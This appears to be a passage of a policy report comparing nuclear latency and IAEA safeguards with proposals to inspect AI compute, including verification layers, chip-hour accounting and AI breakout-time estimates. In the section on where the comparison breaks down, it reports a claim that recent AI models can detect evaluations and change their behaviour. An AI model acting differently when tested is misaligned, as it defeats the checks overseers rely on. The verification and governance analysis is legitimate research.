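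Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and they required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. In their statistical analysis, they treated a country as latent if it had at least one operating plant and no bomb, so a country with a single small laboratory counted the same as Japan.

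Ten of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons, but this does not mean that a latent state has a one-in-three chance of doing so. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states built their first plants to make bombs, and all had tested one before the NPT existed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. As far as anyone knows, North Korea is the only state to have built a bomb after bringing a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. This is a good record for the treaty, although states that wanted weapons could stay out of it.

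### Whether latency deters attack

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, describes three ways a state without a bomb might still deter an enemy. Its government can threaten to acquire nuclear weapons if others challenge it, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977. It can threaten to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Or it can come so close to a bomb that its enemies are unsure whether it already has one. In the early 1990s, for example, the CIA thought there was about an even chance that North Korea had one or two bombs.

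The enemy may respond to these threats by attacking before the bomb is ready. Latency could therefore make a state safer or less safe, and researchers have studied past military disputes to find out which.

Fuhrmann and Tkach used data on which countries started military disputes with which others in each year from 1945 to 2000. They added latency to an existing statistical model of such disputes. With the other variables held at their averages, a latent state was nearly 40 percent less likely to be a target. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for which states were actively pursuing nuclear weapons.

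Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark found instead that latency did not change a state's chance of being a target or help it win concessions through threats. They also found that latency made American economic sanctions more likely, and that latent states started more disputes. *When personalism matters* (2024) attributes the additional disputes to personalist dictatorships, in which one leader faces no strong domestic check, and concludes that latency emboldens such leaders more than others.

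The disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, and there are other reasons to be careful with the 40 percent figure. The model's many entries come from about 30 latent states, each paired with different countries. Fuhrmann and Tkach allowed for repeated entries within each pair, but that does not fully correct for the same state appearing in several pairs, as Japan does with China and North Korea. The estimate is therefore probably less certain than it looks. Also, 21 of their 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and a plant cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

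### How close is too close

States may bargain best with a moderate amount of latency. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied states that used the threat of building a bomb to get concessions from the United States, and found a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with very little latency cannot make a believable threat. When a state has almost finished a bomb, its threat is believable, but Washington has less reason to trust its promise to stop in return for a concession. Volpe developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, with case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. He placed the sweet spot around the point where a state is gaining the ability to make fissile material.

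Fuhrmann thinks being closer to a bomb strengthens deterrence, as long as others believe the state will not build one. He therefore divided latent states by their political aims. He called a programme "unrestrained" if the leadership had decided to build a bomb, gave the work high priority with broad domestic support, and did not intend to turn back. All other programmes were "restrained", including those of governments that were hedging.

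One of his tests used United Nations votes to measure how similar the foreign policies of rival states were from 1946 to 2010. He compared changes over time in pairs where one state gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with changes in similar pairs where neither did. When the new latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the programme was unrestrained, their policies became 10 to 32 percent less similar. In other tests, restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Unrestrained programmes brought arms races and a risk of preventive attack.

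This is the most careful test so far, and it helps to explain why the earlier studies disagreed, since they grouped restrained and unrestrained programmes together. But greater similarity in UN votes does not show which rival changed its position. The latent state may have moved towards its rival to improve relations, rather than gaining influence over it. The division between restrained and unrestrained programmes also relies partly on hindsight, and it is easier to call a programme restrained when it never produced a bomb.

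Fuhrmann also acknowledges that deterrence depends on what a state's enemies think it is doing, and that officials in the same government can disagree about this. His data record only what the state was doing, so he came to regard his statistics as secondary to his case studies.

In April 2025, Fuhrmann (2025) wrote in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Iran had all the technology it needed for latent deterrence, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build nuclear weapons. He thought Iran might still deter an attack if it could convince its enemies that its centrifuges and uranium would survive one. Israel attacked two months later. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had restarted its weapons programme, so its nuclear programme was arguably restrained by Fuhrmann's definition, yet latency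 did not prevent the attack. His theory can explain this by pointing to Israeli perceptions, but its reliance on perceptions makes it hard to test in advance.

### States that want a bomb also want the plants

States choose whether to become latent, which creates a problem for all these studies that better statistics can only partly solve. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 32 states that had ever been latent. Ten built nuclear weapons, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. The paper found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states acquired latency, but energy needs generally did not.

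A made-up example shows why this makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a bomb. Sixteen of them build enrichment plants, and so do four of the 80 states that have no interest in weapons. Later, eight of the 16 build bombs. An observer would see that 8 of the 20 latent states, those with enrichment plants, armed themselves and that none of the 80 states without plants did. It would look as if enrichment plants made states want nuclear weapons, when in fact the states that built bombs had wanted them before they built the plants.

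Even so, the eight states could not have built their bombs without the plants, so limiting latency can be worthwhile even if latency never changes what a government wants. But the limits would also apply to the four states that only wanted fuel.

The same problem could bias estimates of deterrence in either direction. A state in a dangerous region has more reason to seek latency and is also more likely to be attacked, which would make latency look harmful. A rich state under American protection can easily afford a fuel plant and is unlikely to be attacked, which would make latency look useful. Comparing the same states over time, as Fuhrmann did, removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but not the effect of a change, such as a new government, that leads a state both to build a plant and to alter its foreign policy.

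Documents and interviews can show what leaders believed. In 1978, for instance, Brazil's National Security Council wrote that latency increased the country's bargaining power. This is good evidence that governments pursue latency for influence, but Brazil's officials may have been wrong about how much influence they gained.

### Why other governments accept Japan's latency

Japan enriches uranium, has reprocessed spent fuel, and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Almost 9 tonnes of this is in Japan, and the rest is in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan alone amounts to more than 1,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could make a crude bomb within a year, and Fuhrmann cites other estimates ranging from under six months to two years.

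The IAEA has nevertheless drawn the broader conclusion for Japan every year for two decades, because Japan declares its plutonium, lets inspectors measure it, and has shown no sign of hiding additional plutonium.

Civilian need explains only part of Japan's plutonium stock. Japan meant to use the plutonium in breeder reactors, but in 2016 it decided to close its main breeder, Monju, and only a few of its ordinary reactors burn plutonium fuel. In 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission said that the stock, then about 47 tonnes, would not grow. This voluntary promise limits latency directly, but Japan's safeguards agreement did not require it.

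The American alliance probably matters more. Japan has less need for a bomb while the United States defends it, and could lose that protection by building one. Japan has also been open about its programme. Whitlark and Mehta, drawing on their research with Mattiacci in *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022), report that the United States makes more offers of cooperation to latent states whose programmes are in the open. Japanese law has restricted nuclear energy to peaceful purposes since 1955, and its governments have said since 1967 that they will not make or possess nuclear weapons.

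| | Japan | Iran in June 2025 | Do safeguards check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared material close to weapons use | More than 1,000 significant quantities of plutonium | 10.6 significant quantities of 60 percent uranium | Yes |
| Undeclared material | No sign of any | Some old material unaccounted for | Yes, as far as inspectors have access |
| Civilian use for the material | Some, but slow | Almost none | No |
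| Relationship with the United States | Ally | Adversary | No |
| Intention to build a weapon | Few governments suspect one | Disputed | No |

Judged by the amount of material alone, Japan would be the more alarming of the two. The Netherlands is a more extreme case. Hardly anyone worries about a Dutch breakout, yet the Urenco plant at Almelo has a capacity of roughly 5 million SWU a year, enough on paper to do the enrichment work for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, in about nine hours. Reconnecting the cascades would take much longer.

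Acceptance of a country's latency also depends on who is judging. China has repeatedly objected to Japan's plutonium. Japan gets some of the benefits of hedging, whether or not it intends to hedge. Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, said that the country's latency had "very great defensive deterrent functions". Fuhrmann reports that Joe Biden, as US vice president, warned Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea.

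### South Korea and Saudi Arabia ask for the same

South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but has enriched and reprocessed only on a laboratory scale. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, it may enrich American-supplied uranium only with American consent and only to below 20 percent. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The fact sheet included no date for building a plant and no limit on its size.

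Like Japan, South Korea is an American ally, but its intentions are less clear. In polls over many years, around 70 percent of South Koreans have said they want their country to have nuclear weapons, and politicians have openly discussed the idea. In 2004 the government also admitted that its scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The quantities were much smaller than Iran's and the government cooperated quickly, though friendly governments on the Board probably helped too.

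Saudi Arabia is further from a bomb than South Korea, because it has no power reactors or enrichment plant. According to Global Security Review, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear agreement in 2026 that gives the kingdom a path to enriching uranium on its own soil. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Fuhrmann calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation, and an enrichment plant would make it more believable.

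Safeguards would apply to a Saudi plant, but as of 2025 Saudi Arabia had no Additional Protocol in force. Without one, the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion. The agreement could also affect Saudi Arabia's neighbours. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but it can ask to renegotiate if another state in the region gets better terms.

### A substitute for weapons, or a step towards them

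Fuhrmann believes that latency is, on balance, good for the NPT. It gives a worried government a "halfway option" with some of the benefits of a bomb, and he expects more states would build weapons if latency had no political value. He also finds that states rarely abandon the effort once they have fully committed to a bomb. Most of the governments that seem to have abandoned it were hedging all along, which suggests that hedging can be a stable policy. The writer Jonathan Schell went further in 1984 and proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their own weapons and rely on the ability to rebuild them.

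Latency works least well for the states most likely to want it. Fuhrmann says a country that fears a rapid invasion would have to be within days of a bomb for latency to help. But a state that close gives its enemies the strongest reason to attack first, and Iran was in roughly this position in June 2025.

Whitlark and Mehta stress the opposite danger, that a state can acquire latency legally and then use it to build weapons. Albert Wohlstetter had raised this danger in 1976. Other states often learn too late that the state's intentions have changed, and its rivals may want enrichment plants too. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, accepts that states close to having a bomb seem to gain some deterrent power, but calls latency a "slippery" concept. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warn that AI may improve states'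 ability to hide weapons work faster than it improves inspectors' ability to find it.

In August 1990, just after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce one bomb by April 1991. His engineers planned to use highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They did not finish before Iraq lost the war. Inspectors had records of the fuel, but as with North Korea's fuel rods, this did not stop the government from planning to use it.

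On the evidence so far, most latent states do not go on to build weapons, and latency is most dangerous in a state that has powerful enemies and is very close to being able to build a bomb. Safeguards could not easily single out such states, because inspectors would have to judge alliances and intentions. A general limit on enrichment capacity would restrict the Netherlands, Germany and Japan most.

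A limit on the material itself would be better targeted. In June 2025, Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium, so a rule against producing it would have required almost no change from the others. A similar limit on separated plutonium would be harder to agree on, because Japan would have to give up most of its stock.

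## 2023–2026: Proposals to inspect AI development, and what they would leave permitted

*Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023 by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee the most powerful AI systems. This international authority would have power over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect and audit the project's systems, test them against safety standards, and restrict how widely the project deployed them. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit.

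The post also suggested that governments or developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, which would have limited latency directly. The inspection idea attracted more attention, and by 2025 researchers had worked it out in some technical detail.

### From a blog post to treaty designs

Most proposals for AI inspections would count compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, much as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Governments can restrict who gets the chips, and engineers can count the operations the chips perform. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to detect, restrict and measure.

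Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would check that each member state properly regulates its largest AI developers, and might later inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to states that the agency had not certified. Members would keep a registry of chips, each with its own identity number, and auditors would check a random sample.

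Under Belfield's proposed agreement, states that accept inspection gain access to chips. The NPT similarly offered help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for safeguards, and some states used that help to build up latency. A state that complied with Belfield's agreement could import the chips it would need if it later decided to stop complying. Belfield does suggest that regulators might eventually approve each of the largest training runs in advance, which would restrict how a state used its chips while it stayed in the agreement.

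*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also models its binding rules and technical inspections on the NPT and the IAEA. It goes further than Belfield on enforcement by proposing chips that stop working after a set number of operations or without a current licence. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on developing and deploying the most advanced AI.

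### What inspectors would check

The fullest technical account is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of whom work at the research institute RAND. They started from a framework that the IAEA uses, so their scheme has a familiar shape. Organisations declare the large groups of AI chips they own and what they have used them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

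1. The chips really did the work that the owner declared.
2. That work obeyed the agreed rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large group of chips that they failed to declare.

If all four are true, no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the agreement. The scheme is only as reliable as its weakest check, because a state that wanted to cheat would look for that one.

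For the first check, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen segments of a training run on chips they trust and see whether they get roughly the same results. For the second, they would test the finished model, for example to see how much it would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The third is compute accounting, which resembles a material balance. Inspectors would estimate the chips' total work from power use and other measurements, then compare it with the declared work.

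The fourth check would track chips from the factory to their destruction. Random sampling would work well for this. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and a violator would need to move 10,000 of them to an undeclared site. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use, trying to locate about 300 randomly chosen chips would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling is reliable only if the registry is complete, and tracing chips that companies have already sold would be difficult.

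Developers would not let a rival government copy their models, so inspectors would have to work without seeing most of what they were checking. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a computer cluster that both sides help guard. The inspectors would control the machines, and the developer would control what left the building, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a simpler form of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

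The scheme covers only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. This exempts universities and small companies from inspection. It also leaves out most small experiments and small-scale uses of a powerful model, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such uses could still be dangerous.

### Which layers of verification exist

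Baker and colleagues describe six ways, or "layers", of making these checks. Each layer could in principle handle all four checks by itself, so a failure in one would not ruin the system.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep signed records of what they ran | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough for use between rivals |
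| Network taps | Record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to check declared work | Power meters exist, but methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
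| National intelligence | Look for violations without the other state's help | Already operating, but hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people are available now, but the three that rely on hardware are not ready for a treaty. Chip security is a particular problem. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's versions of the relevant features. Makers can seldom fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion by the paper's calculation.

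The layers that rely on people are effective because large AI projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, and any of them might talk. But Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the development work, which would leave fewer people who know what a company is doing.

Ansari reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after rating 20 hardware mechanisms. The ones most useful for verifying a treaty were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, as is software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use. The software was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, though only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years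 to become common enough. Existing EU regulations rely on companies to report their own compute, as did the American rules that President Trump revoked in 2025.

### The nuclear terms and their AI equivalents

| Nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Declared material | Chips and data centres that their owners have reported |
| Undeclared material | Large groups of chips that nobody has reported |
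| Diversion | Unreported large-scale use of chips |
| Material balance | Compute accounting |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident cases and cameras in data centres |
| Significant quantity | None agreed |
| Latency | Permitted chips, model weights, skilled staff and research |

The match is closest for declarations and looser further down the table. When a state diverts uranium from a plant, the plant's stock no longer matches its records. But a chip that has spent a month on a secret project is still in its rack afterwards, so inspectors have to account for chips' time as well as their number. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour.

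Baker and colleagues' second check is whether declared work obeys the rules. It has no close counterpart in a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which sets no limit on enrichment. It more closely resembles inspections under the JCPOA, which verified that Iran kept enrichment within the 3.67 percent limit. An AI agreement could include a similar limit, and the same inspection methods would work wherever it was set. How much latency an agreement leaves therefore depends mostly on what governments are willing to restrict.

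Some parts of AI latency would be easier to restrict than others. Inspectors can count chips and test a declared model, but after the test the developer still has the file containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Staff would also keep what they learned from their research, as Iranian engineers kept their knowledge of centrifuges and explosives under the JCPOA. Even an agreement that halted work on a dangerous model would normally leave the developer with the chips, the weights and the people.

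### A country that passes every check

Suppose an agreement forbids using more than 400 million chip-hours to train a single model. A country has 500,000 identical chips and has declared them all. Over 90 days the chips provide 1,080 million chip-hours, which inspectors account for as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running models for customers | 500 million |
| Training one new model | 350 million |
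| Research experiments | 150 million |
| Idle or under repair | 80 million |
| **Total declared** | **1,080 million** |
| **Total available** | **1,080 million** |
| **Unaccounted for** | **0** |

The country passes all four checks. Its declarations are accurate, the new model is within the limit, the chips did nothing else, and there are no undeclared chips. The accounts would also balance if the country had trained no model and spent the 350 million chip-hours on weather forecasts.

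But the new model is only 50 million chip-hours short of the limit. If the government withdrew from the agreement and continued training the model on every chip, it would pass the limit in about four days. A real training run could not use all the chips that efficiently, but a tenth of them would be enough to pass the limit in six weeks. The permitted model is like uranium enriched to 60 percent, because most of the work is already done and the inspectors have approved it.

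Baker and colleagues warn that estimates from sensors outside the chips will be imprecise. In this example, a 5 percent error would be 54 million chip-hours, which is more than the gap between the model and the limit. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem, because the normal error in their plutonium accounts can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

### Where the comparison breaks down

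The 400 million chip-hours in this example is an invented figure, and no one has a well-founded one to replace it. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful quantity because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and Belfield notes that developers often learn of a capability after training or even after release. Governments also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that IAEA inspectors count physical things, while inspectors of AI capabilities would have nothing comparable to count. Inspectors could test models directly instead, but Rost adds that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour.

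Another difference is that model weights can be copied. An inspector can notice that a cylinder of uranium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Research findings spread even more easily, through publications and people changing jobs. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a state. A stolen or published model could give a country latency that it never had to build or declare. The country would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, so this is a better argument for counting chips than for giving up on inspection.

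Chips also have far more civilian uses than the most sensitive nuclear materials. Iran's 60 percent uranium aroused suspicion largely because Iran had almost no civilian use for it. A country with a million AI chips can point to hospitals, banks and search engines that use them, so the size of its stock is weak evidence of its intentions. A cap on chips would also impose economic costs on every large economy, unlike a ban on producing highly enriched uranium.

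As researchers find more efficient methods, the same chips can train a more capable model, and no inspector sees anything change. Stored uranium does not improve in this way. Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing violations of a fixed limit indefinitely is probably not viable. They think inspection could instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than comparisons with the NPT suggest.

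Finally, the organisations closest to the limits an AI agreement would set include private companies. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest. A company may have its headquarters in one country, its chips in another and its customers in a third, so it can be unclear which country's latency the chips add to. If an AI agreement exempted the leading powers from inspection, as the NPT does, it would leave out the United States and China, the two countries it was mainly meant to cover.

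### Where AI may be easier to control

The supply of advanced chips is unusually concentrated. Belfield reports that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A. Q. Khan could buy centrifuge parts from a range of firms, but a government that wanted to make its own advanced chips would have to reproduce some of the most difficult manufacturing in the world.

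Large AI projects are also hard to hide. Marvin Miller estimated that a small secret centrifuge plant would need less than 100 kilowatts of power. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, at least 50,000 times as much and about what a city of a million people uses. Smaller projects would be easier to hide, and spreading training over several sites is becoming more practical, but a violator would still need thousands of chips and the power and staff to run them.

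Engineers might build the limit into the chip by making it require a regularly renewed licence. The chip would then stop being useful soon after its owner left the agreement. This would address latency itself, because the chips would no longer be a ready means of breakout. Nobody can make uranium that resists further enrichment, although the planners of 1946 hoped that denaturing would have a similar effect on reactor fuel. Licensing would also give the issuer great power over other countries' economies, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The necessary tamper-proof hardware does not exist yet.

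These advantages may not last. Ansari warns that chip-making could remain concentrated for only about as long as it takes to develop and install the hardware for inspecting it.

### The argument over the IAEA model

When OpenAI made its proposal in 2023, Quartz pointed out that North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors and that budget cuts had made it hard for the agency to keep up with its work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objections it collected are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the risks. Another, drawn from the failed American plan of 1946, is that rivals are unlikely to accept a proposal that makes one country's lead permanent. *The Open-Weight Paradox*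 (2026) adds that AI develops much faster than diplomats negotiate, and that the industry might capture its own regulator.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. She finds that many researchers use nuclear history to learn what would *not* work for AI, or to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before, and neither purpose requires the two technologies to be alike. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared dangers can lead rivals to cooperate quickly and deeply, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. Reliable inspection might also let exporters replace broad bans on chip sales with narrower rules. The IAEA relies on seals that show when someone has opened them. Ansari considers this the right standard for AI as well, and thinks critics should not expect hardware that nobody can tamper with.

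The defenders have the stronger argument about North Korea, where inspectors caught a false declaration within a year and governments failed to act on it. The critics' point about speed is harder to answer. After finding Iran in non-compliance in 2025, the IAEA's Board took 15 months to report it to the Security Council, and AI capabilities can change a lot in that time.

Much of this debate is about whether inspectors could catch cheating. The hypothetical country with 500,000 chips had not cheated, so better detection would not have made its position less worrying to its neighbours.

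### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has agreed to international inspection of AI development, but the United States and China are talking about AI. They held a round of talks in September 2026, when President Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each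 side would have to tell the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump did not specify any, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

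Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because it concerns how commanders make decisions and involves no material that inspectors could count. It also restricts only the use of AI. Nothing the two governments have announced would require either to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit training runs.

American export controls are the main restraint on latency in force today, and China has not agreed to them. By the time of a summit in Beijing in May, Washington had relaxed some of its rules and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry,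 which he thought was many years behind. Nuclear export controls also pushed some governments to develop their own enrichment.

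## 2025–2026: Estimates of AI breakout time and proposals to lengthen it

AI breakout time is the time a state would need to go from what an agreement permits to a prohibited or dangerous AI capability. If computing power were the only obstacle, the calculation would look like the one for centrifuges:

AI breakout time = computation still needed ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each)

Suppose an agreement lets a country keep 100,000 AI chips for ordinary uses, such as running existing models for customers. Each chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100 and can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed. If the government broke the agreement and used every chip to train one model, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and 10^26 in about 29 days.

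| Chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the smaller amount as a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

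Like the enrichment times, these are lower bounds. The engineers would also need training data, software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and time to refine the model afterwards. But a government could prepare most of this before it broke the agreement.

### Why training compute is a rough guide

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability itself. They propose limiting compute instead because it is easier to define and measure, and because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

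Part of the difficulty is that training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the training process rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

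Developers can also give a finished model more computing power each time it answers a question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities started to improve faster at about the time developers increased their use of this method and of reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because that measure allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools. So a model's capability depends on how people use it as well as on how much computation went into training it.

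Some companies have suggested limiting pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on loss limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

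Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it falls when researchers find better methods as well as when they use more chips. However, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers held at a loss limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. They would still be complying with the limit, but would need less time to pass it.

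### Better methods on the same chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the country with 100,000 chips would have a shorter breakout time every year without acquiring anything new.

| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed to match a 10^26 model | Time on 100,000 chips |
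|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day |

The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a software update that tripled the output of every centrifuge in Iran.

Progress is also uneven. The same research estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. An agreement that assumes steady progress could lose much of its breakout time with little warning.

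The threefold estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much AI research, and recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models released since 2022. It reports that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

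More chips, better methods or both could produce such a fall. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) gives the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem early in 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research, and used compute it had not been able to exploit.

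This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to be cautious about projecting the faster rate forward. But if gw is right, a developer accumulated methods and chips for two years, then used them to build better models within months. A country under a training limit could prepare for breakout the same way.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. International inspectors would have the same problem, because the information they need to estimate one country's breakout time could shorten another's.

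Breakout time depends partly on whether AI can keep speeding up research when the number of chips is fixed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this process into steps: more capable models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so extra research work may eventually achieve little. Davidson concludes that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about a chip shortage, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

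Some methods also help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A limit on large runs would stop researchers from discovering or testing some of these methods. Davidson thinks this would probably slow progress only a little, but says companies have not published the data needed to check.

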